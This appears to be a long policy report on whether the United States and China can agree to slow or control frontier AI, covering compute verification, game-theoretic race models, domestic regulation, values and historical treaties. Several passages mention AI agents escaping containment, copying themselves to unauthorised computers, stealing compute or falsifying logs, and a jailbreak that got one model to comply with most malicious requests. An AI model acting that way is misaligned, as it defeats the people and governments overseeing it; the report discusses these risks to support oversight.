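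Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including a 2024 review by Akash Wasil and colleagues and a 2025 one by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Most focused more on watching known facilities than on finding hidden ones, but the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the necessary compute shrinks.

How serious a threat a hidden project poses depends on what the governments have promised. If they only slow down for a year or two, a hidden project with a few thousand chips would probably stay behind the developers working openly, who use far more. If they halt development for decades, the hidden project has no such competition and gains from every improvement in methods and chips. Today's verification methods are therefore much better suited to a short slowdown than to a long ban.

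### What is ready now

Engineers began testing several of these methods on real hardware in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s. Devices on the network record the chips' traffic, and a second system repeats some of the calculations. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted H100 servers with monitoring equipment and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too, so its results should be more convincing than a vendor's own.

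Another trial may take place in the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Emirati AI company, has agreed to build monitoring into its data centres so that American officials can see who uses the chips, according to a report carried by MEXC. This is useful practice, but G42 depends on the United States for chips, whereas China would insist on checking American data centres in return.

Officials also need the staff and legal powers to use these tools. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China regulates its developers more heavily but divides the work among several agencies. Neither the United States nor China could staff a large inspection programme at present. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)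 notes that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

Chinese and American researchers have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They accept that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Joint work matters more here than in most engineering because Chinese officials will not trust a sensor that only Americans have examined.

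For now, the two governments could make promises about things they can already see. They could declare every data centre above 10 megawatts, use satellites to check the list, and allow a few visits. This would not show whether either country was training a forbidden model, but an undeclared site would be a violation that neither could easily explain away. They could add power sensors if the trials go well, and wait to limit particular training runs until inspectors can check what the chips compute.

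## Whether rivals have reason to keep an agreement

Inspectors can tell a government that its rival has broken a promise, but often only afterwards. Before signing, the government would also want to know whether the rival has good reason to keep its word. Game theorists study this by giving each outcome a payoff, a number for how much each side values it, and working out which choice serves each side best. Nobody can measure these payoffs for AI, but writing them down shows which beliefs would lead a country to race.

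### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to take care or to race. If both take care, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful country gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does. Trusting the rival more does not change this, because if the rival takes care with probability *p*, taking care yields 3*p* points on average and racing yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is always one point more. Both countries therefore race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 3.

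If racing also endangers the racer, because a country that lost control of its own AI would suffer along with everyone else, the payoff of 4 might fall to 2. Each country would then prefer to keep the promise if the other does. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare.

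| Rival's choice | Payoff for care | Payoff for racing, prisoner's dilemma | Payoff for racing, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Races | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, care is still worth 3*p*, but racing is worth only 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Care is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. If care brings its benefit only when two other countries are both careful, and each is careful independently with probability *p*, then *p*² must exceed one half, so *p* must exceed about 0.71. With five others, *p* must exceed about 0.87. Countries watch each other, though, so their choices are unlikely to be independent, and one country's care might encourage the rest.

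A promise alone should not raise *p* by much, even in a stag hunt. A country that intends to race gets 2 points if its rival is careful and 1 if the rival races, so it would promise to be careful as readily as an honest country. Inspections are more convincing, and so are sacrifices that the other side can see, such as the pause that Lifland wants the United States to make first.

### How much danger turns one game into the other

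A common defence of racing is that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, points out that this argument assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and rejects that assumption. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a main reason for racing, the prospect of a decisive military advantage, to argue against it. If superintelligence would bring such an advantage, they argue, a race for it would make war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

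Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculate when a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates at the expense of safety, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe. A careful country facing an accelerating one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival thus has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c* and a stag hunt if it is less.

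For example, suppose first place is worth 10 points and second place 2, and a careful country still wins a quarter of the time against a rival that accelerates. Accelerating then gains a country 0.25 × 8, or 2 points, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma only if the harm from the added risk is below 2 points. When the harm is 3 points, a country should take care if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. When the harm is 10 points, it needs to be only one-fifth sure.

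In this model, a country that is certain its rival will race does better to race too, however great the danger. One racing country already brings the full danger, so the other cannot reduce it by holding back. In reality, a second racer probably adds to the danger, so a sufficiently frightened government might hold back even if its rival did not.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this. They assume that a country which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they measure how bad the catastrophe would be against the value of a safe win. They consider evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything. If the catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause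 if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. By this standard, anyone who thinks racing carries a 15% risk of human extinction should want to pause. The results depend heavily on the 15%, and Roussel and colleagues are not neutral, since two of the seven belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that states care about relative capability. It defines each state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone loses. The formula leaves out catastrophe because it treats defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. But two states that cared only about the difference between their capabilities would lose nothing by slowing down equally, so either would refuse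 only if it expected the other to cheat.

### The "Racing to the precipice" model

Countries and companies choose how much care to take, as well as whether to take any. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

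A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.5 but has an even chance of causing a disaster. The closer the teams are in capability, the more often skimping on safety decides the race.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so with an enmity of 1 it considers losing to that rival as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas, when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2.

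| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. If no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, each team expects to win half the time in a race of two and a fifth of the time in a race of five. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount in both races, but a team in the larger race is less likely to win and face the consequences.

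Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous because a team can then see when a rival is close. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. At half that enmity, the chance falls to 60%. A leader that did not know how close its rival was would have less reason to take such a risk.

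Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

### How well the model fits 2026

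The model fits competition among American companies best. The leading companies are nearly level and follow each other's releases closely, and in the model the leader takes the least care under these conditions. China is further behind, so in the model it puts less pressure on the leader.

Other assumptions are now less realistic. The race in the model ends when one team builds its AI, and only that team can cause a disaster. Real developers replace their AI systems every few months and can come second without going out of business, so they have less reason to take risks to come first. But the Hugging Face attack happened before any developer had won the race, and a company in fifth place could have had a similar accident. The model therefore probably overstates the pressure to finish first and understates the danger from having many developers.

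It also has each team choose a safety level once, with no chance to react to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms only race if the risk is low and only pace themselves if it is high, while in between either can happen. Two equally capable firms earn more by pacing once the risk of disaster from racing outweighs the growth they give up. For example, if their profits would grow by 6% a year while racing and 2% while pacing, a constant risk of about 4% a year would be enough to make pacing worthwhile.

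When the firms in this model pace themselves, the one behind still goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits once it has gotten as far ahead of safety research as it is willing to. The two economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China. China would probably find such an arrangement easier to accept than one that kept it in second place, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

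Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The results are compatible because the teams Armstrong and colleagues study can't respond to each other, so they use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can notice a rival speeding up and speed up in return, and the prospect of this deters both from speeding up. The longer a firm can hide a new model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Openness about unreleased models is therefore most useful when it comes with an agreement, and companies that reveal how far along they are without one may only make each other nervous.

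### Changing the payoffs

A country with a long lead gives up little by taking care, but its lead makes a joint pause less attractive to the country behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that would win 73% of the time when both countries make the same choice will join a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The country behind joins only once the figure reaches 2.8. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* reports a similar effect among players of a game. American chip controls may therefore make it easier for Washington to slow down but harder for Beijing to promise the same.

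Shared benefits would help more, because they make careful cooperation more valuable or losing less harmful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end their analysis by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since cooperation could bring benefits of its own, and keeping the payoff for racing alone at 3. A country should then take care if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the loser of the race suffered a loss equal to only 70% of the prize, evenly matched rivals would agree to a mutual pause at a threshold of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

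A country that won a decisive advantage could break a promise to share the benefits. Sharing something now, such as medical uses of existing models, would be more convincing.

Penalties reduce the incentive to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains 1 point by racing against a careful rival, so a penalty worth more than 1 point would deter it if detection were certain. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to exceed 2 points.

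Trump and Xi could threaten each other's trade to deter cheating. Their governments have agreed to set up a Board of Trade to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times. But a government that expected AGI to bring it a decisive advantage would probably give up far more trade than that to get it. Sanctions also take time to work, and a country that already had the advantage might not care about them.

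### Repeated dealings when the end is near

Governments that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a broken promise by breaking their own. Suppose the United States and China play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each agrees to take care until the other cheats, then to race forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A government that cheats gains 1 point in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Each government therefore does at least as well by keeping its promise if the chance of another year is at least one in three.

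AGI could end the game, however, and the country that cheated might win far more than one extra point. If cheating brought 10 points instead of 4, the chance of another year would have to be at least 78% for the countries to have reason to keep the agreement. Abraham and colleagues include this in a second version of their model, where AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until then. Cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With a 5% chance in each round, the countries can expect an average of 19 rounds of ordinary returns before AGI arrives. With a 50% chance, the average is one.

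An agreement on the final stages would therefore be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Two governments might keep their promises for years while AGI seemed distant, then break them as it came close. Repeated summits help build an agreement, but in the final stages governments would need to detect violations quickly and believe that racing was dangerous to themselves. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that accounting for risks that build up along the way could create the conditions for cooperation.

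### Domestic politics and companies

The models treat each country as a single player with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians also play "nested games" at home, where an American president thinks about the next election while the dangers of AI may come after it. A new president can also undo a predecessor's promise. The Geneva talks ended with Biden's term, and Beijing would have to consider whether Trump's successor would keep any deal Trump made.

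Companies may also face a different game from their countries, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while the public would suffer the full harm of a catastrophe. The payoff for racing alone might then be 4 for a company and 2 for its home country. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms would lose in a catastrophe, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also took account of the harm to society. A company that considers only its own payoff has good reason to lobby against limits that would benefit its country.

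Nvidia sells more chips when its customers race each other, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the Trump–Xi summits in May and September, The Straits Times reported. His attendance does not show that he argued against limits, and he may well have cared more about selling chips to China. Few companies that favor limits have comparable access.

Some companies would gain from limits, though. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe for an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms, which would enforce standards for distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. Firms would join to sell to governments at higher prices, avoid exclusion from profitable markets, and get state help in meeting the standards. The same incentives could sustain a safety agreement, but they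 could also lead established companies to write rules that shut out newcomers.

### What Trump and Xi seem to believe

The two countries' leaders will act according to the game they think they are playing, even if they are really in a different one. In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

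In September, after two Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could lead to human extinction, Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). On a phone call with Huang that month, he said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

Trump has since softened. At a rally in Arizona on 14 October, he said that AI could become "too 'super'" and that "you have to keep an eye on it", according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported that in a CBS interview in November he called the risks manageable and said he did not "mind guardrails". But he opposed rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. By then the Democrats had won the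 midterm elections, and he said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. He may have softened because he had become more worried about AI or because he had noticed that voters were more worried.

None of these statements suggests that he thinks an American lead would endanger Americans. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he called AI the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution. A leader who thinks AI is almost entirely good might prefer both countries racing to both holding back. Game theorists call that a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and no agreement to slow down can last in one. China regulates its developers more heavily than the United States does, but he told CBS that "China has no guardrails", and a president who believes that will expect China to race.

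Xi's beliefs are harder to judge. He often says that humans must keep control of AI, and some Chinese officials seem to take the danger seriously but to think it is a long way off. A 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI. But Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That was a company's plan, and both pieces of evidence are about a year old. A government that thinks the final stages are distant could promise care in them now without giving up much, then reconsider when they arrive.

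Roussel and colleagues believe fear of losing control is growing among those who matter. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration and Biden's 2023 executive order. These are good evidence of what researchers and the public think, but weaker evidence of what present leaders think. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and governments have signed weaker declarations since Bletchley.

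The two leaders seem to agree on some care over incidents and terrorism, but not on slowing development. Both would have to change their minds before they could agree on that. If Xi came to value racing alone at 2 points but knew that Trump still valued it at 4, he would expect Trump to race and would do better to race too.

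## Whether differing values prevent agreement

Leaders who feared the same accident might still refuse a deal because of who the other party is. People who say that American and Chinese values are too far apart for a deal often combine three separate claims: that the two governments want different things from AI, that they mean different things by "safety", and that each thinks the other's promises are worthless. Careful drafting can settle what the terms mean, and inspections can make up for some distrust, but neither helps much if the governments want incompatible things.

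### The Chinese word for safety

Chinese officials call AI safety *anquan*, which also means security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, explains that the word can refer to extreme risks from powerful AI, to protecting models from hackers, or to keeping politically sensitive content out of their answers. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. For years Communist Party leaders called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the context suggests that they meant national control over the technology more than engineers' control over its behaviour.

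The political meaning has the most legal force. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a standard that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standard lists 31 risks for developers to guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. One set of sample questions tests whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Companies cannot legally launch a model in China until they file it with the regulator and meet its standards.

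Ten of the 17 companies that signed China's voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to this standard. The China Media Project therefore warns Western researchers not to assume that the signatories meant the same thing by "safety" as an American developer would. The warning is fair, but a company that filters political content can also take care to isolate its experiments.

Other Chinese documents treat catastrophe separately from censorship. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, listing it alongside food safety and protection against biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content in another section. A leading standards body went further in September 2025 with its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) says the framework shows growing concern about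 the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

These documents are mostly guidance. The AI clause that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, and China's guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, as the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* reported. Chinese developers therefore have clearer legal duties over what their chatbots say about Taiwan than over whether a research agent can escape.

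The ambiguity makes it harder to define incidents for the US–China channel, because Chinese officials could report an American chatbot's answer about Taiwan as a safety incident. Negotiators could avoid this by defining incidents as specific events, such as an AI system copying itself to a computer that its operator has not authorised it to use. Such a definition means the same in both languages and does not involve political content.

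### How the domestic rules compare

China's newest AI rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The rules restrict content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or extreme emotional reactions, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The rules' stated aims also include national security. Providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Chinese officials are therefore used to examining AI services before release, which would help with an international standard. But the thresholds are based on user numbers, and a model that a company uses only for its own research has no public users.

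The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has nevertheless created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after officials had examined it, which fits that description. If the think tank is right, the US government could make its companies comply with an international agreement, but Chinese negotiators would have no published US standard to compare with their own.

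On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
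- A committee of the board receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026), Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought this much better than companies grading only their own. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had promised to.

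Trump's signature is the most useful part of the Accord for reaching an agreement with China. He rejects "globalist regulation", but he has endorsed outside audits and alignment monitoring during training. He could ask Xi to get Chinese companies to accept the same measures without creating a global regulator. The Accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

The European Union has gone furthest in making such duties law. Under its AI Act, developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among the risks. The EU retreated somewhat in 2026, when it postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

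| | Main duty before release | Legally binding? | Where loss of control appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Safety assessment and filing for public services | Yes | In guidance |
| United States (federal) | Early government access and outside audits | No | In the Accord's monitoring of alignment |
| European Union | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Yes, except for military uses | In a voluntary code of practice |

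The three legal systems differ less on loss of control than on almost anything else, mainly because none has much binding law on it. A joint rule on containing research agents would therefore require few changes to existing law, whereas a joint rule on what chatbots may say would conflict with free speech in the United States and with censorship in China.

### What people in the two countries fear

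The Chinese public is much more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported by Stanford's AI Index, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the general population. People who like AI products may still fear an uncontrollable system, so the survey is better evidence of how popular a slowdown would be than of whether people want safeguards.

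Chinese and American experts seem closer together. In 2021 Wen Gao, who heads a major Chinese laboratory and has briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on self-improving AGI, which argued that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. American experts disagree about timing too. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people, according to VOA.

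Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in a Jewish World Review column. Chinese academics also have more influence on AI policy than company executives do, whereas in the United States it tends to be the other way round. But the number of papers does not show what leaders would give up for safety. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", in which the Chinese word for "security" is again *anquan*.

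Governments may differ from the public more than they differ from each other. Before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

### How an agreement could serve the wrong values

Inspectors' records of who uses AI chips, and for what, could help a government find citizens running models it disapproves of. Limits on open-weight models could leave people in China with only models that have passed the political tests. An agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe might therefore help entrench surveillance through a system that American negotiators helped design.

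The other worry is that even if states slow down until superintelligence can be built safely, the system that is eventually built might serve one government's aims. The China Media Project points out that some safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian regimes shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. For anyone who shares that view, an agreement that prevented loss of control but left a permanent dictatorship would not be a success.

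The weight of these objections depends on what the agreement contains. A rule that developers must isolate their test environments would give the police no new information about people, but a worldwide register of chips and how people use them would give them a good deal, so negotiators would need to limit who could see the records. China's government will also censor and monitor its citizens whether or not it signs an agreement. The United States should therefore ask whether each measure would make repression easier.

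### The shared wish to keep control

Supporters of narrow cooperation reply that China and the United States need to share only the wish not to lose control of AI. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that the two countries can work together on technical safety without shared laws or aligned regulations. They could do joint research, report incidents and test each other's safeguards by attacking them. An escaped agent that steals computing power would be of no use to either the Communist Party or the Pentagon, and the Party has strong reasons to fear a machine it cannot control because it insists on controlling everything.

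In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest and pragmatic but vital. This approach should suit both the Trump administration, which rejects global regulators, and Chinese leaders, who would be very unlikely to let Americans rewrite their rules on political content.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise recommends that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share research so that they can keep human control of AI despite their rivalry. The reply is convincing for measures like these, which help each country control its own systems, but less so for an agreement that also affects which country gets the most powerful system.

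### Whose instructions an advanced system should follow

The term "human control" does not specify which humans. In both countries the government expects to make the final decision, at least on national security. Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed "any lawful use" of its models, because it wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal court then blocked the designation, according to Fudan University. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

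Chinese developers have to build their government's political priorities into their models before they can release them. The closest American equivalent is a 2025 order that federal agencies buy only models that prioritise accuracy and "ideological neutrality", according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order does not restrict what anyone else may use. An American company can also refuse the government and go to court, while a Chinese company that did so would have little hope of winning. This difference matters more as AI becomes more capable, because a company's ability to refuse is one of the few checks on how a government uses AI.

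Better control of AI systems could even make the rivalry worse. Sheehan recalls that the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because a state can want even its enemy to have some kinds of safety equipment. He adds that no such technology exists yet for AI. If researchers developed it, governments might hesitate to share it. Unlike a lock on a warhead, which does not make the explosion bigger, a method that makes an AI system follow orders reliably also makes it a better weapon or censor.

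A calculation shows when differing values would prevent an agreement. Suppose a government values a controlled superintelligence of its own at 10 points, a rival's at 2, and loss of control at 0. Without an agreement, it expects a 60% chance of finishing first, and whoever finishes first has a 70% chance of keeping control. An agreement would raise the chance of keeping control to 95%.

| Effect of the agreement | Rival's system worth 2 | Rival's system worth 0 |
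|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| More control, but own chance of finishing first falls to 40% | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| More control, own chance stays at 60% | 6.5 | 5.7 |

A government that considered a rival's victory as bad as losing control of AI would refuse an agreement that took away much of its lead. It would accept one that didn't affect its chances of finishing first, however much it disliked the rival's values, unless it thought the rival's victory far worse than loss of control. Opposed values are therefore a much bigger obstacle to a long slowdown, which would probably change who finishes first, than to rules on containment or incident reports.

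The two governments could also agree on a few orders that no system should carry out for anyone, such as making biological weapons or interfering with nuclear command. Americans might want to add mass surveillance to this list and the Chinese might want to add political subversion, but each would probably reject the other's proposal. Even a short list would need technical safeguards that governments could not quietly remove, and nobody knows how to build these.

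### Accusations of copying and suspicions of containment

Americans suspect China of taking their technology. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. The memorandum called for government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence and coordinate their defences, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

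Copying is also a safety concern, because a developer can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. When US government researchers tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 2025 with a common method of getting round safeguards, it complied with 94% of malicious requests, while comparable American models complied with 8%. The result helps explain why American officials might doubt a Chinese assurance that a model is safe, although it does not show that DeepSeek had copied anything, and the model is now old. American officials would also be reluctant to let Chinese researchers study unreleased American models, but the two countries could still exchange warnings about incidents.

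Chinese officials suspect that Americans talk about safety to hold China back. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, Beijing at first saw the decision as American hype or a pretext for keeping the technology from China, as Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Officials then began to worry that American companies could have such tools while Chinese telecom and transport networks remained exposed. That gave China its own reason to discuss misuse and cyberattacks, though it trusted the Americans no more than before.

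American policy gives China reason to be suspicious. Under rules from January 2026, certain Nvidia chips had to pass through the United States for testing before they reached China, and China feared that someone might tamper with them or install a backdoor. Anthropic, the company that warns most prominently about AI's dangers, published its case for tighter chip controls on 14 May, while Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the warnings and the controls serve the same purpose. In a sense they do for Amodei, who wants the controls partly so that the United States can slow down without falling behind.

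Also in DigiChina, Paul Triolo suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of models like Mythos. For example, Americans might use such a model to find flaws in software that both countries run, then share the fixes. This would be better evidence of good faith than another statement about common risks, because the United States would lose some ways of spying on China. US intelligence agencies would probably object for the same reason.

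### What the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963

The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about property, religion, elections and the future of Europe, and each had thousands of people planning the other's destruction. They still reached two agreements in the summer of 1963. The first, the hotline agreement of 20 June, set up a direct teleprinter link, because messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October. The two sides encrypted the messages with commercially available cipher machines, so neither had to show the other its own secret methods. Each side needed staff to read the messages, but the two did not need to share values.

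On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Americans wanted seven inspections a year while the Soviets would accept no more than three. So the treaty banned underground tests only if they spread radioactive debris across a border.

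The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was much easier to accept than an AI slowdown would be. The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect most forbidden tests with their own instruments, without inspectors. Neither had to give up its weapons or stop improving them, and both conducted most of their tests underground after signing. Parents in many countries were worried about radioactive fallout in milk, so leaders could point to a visible harm. A country could also withdraw with three months' notice if it thought extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

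The closest AI equivalent might be a ban on testing hacking agents on systems connected to the internet. Developers could continue such tests on isolated systems, as the nuclear powers continued theirs underground, and the ban would be violated if an agent crossed a border. Detection would be less reliable than for nuclear tests, because fallout carries a physical trace of its origin while an agent can falsify logs. But neither government would have to approve of the other's political system or give up its position in AI development.

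The test ban could take effect without every country joining, but it could not stop countries that stayed out from testing. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

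## Whether Israel and other smaller developers must take part

The 1963 test ban was worth having without France and China because the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the world's nuclear testing. The United States and China build nearly all of today's frontier models, so they could also start an agreement without other countries. How long a two-country agreement would be enough depends on when a third country could train a dangerous model. Israel is a good test case because it has excellent engineers and a government that wants to lead in AI, but very little computing power.

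### Whether Israel is at the frontier

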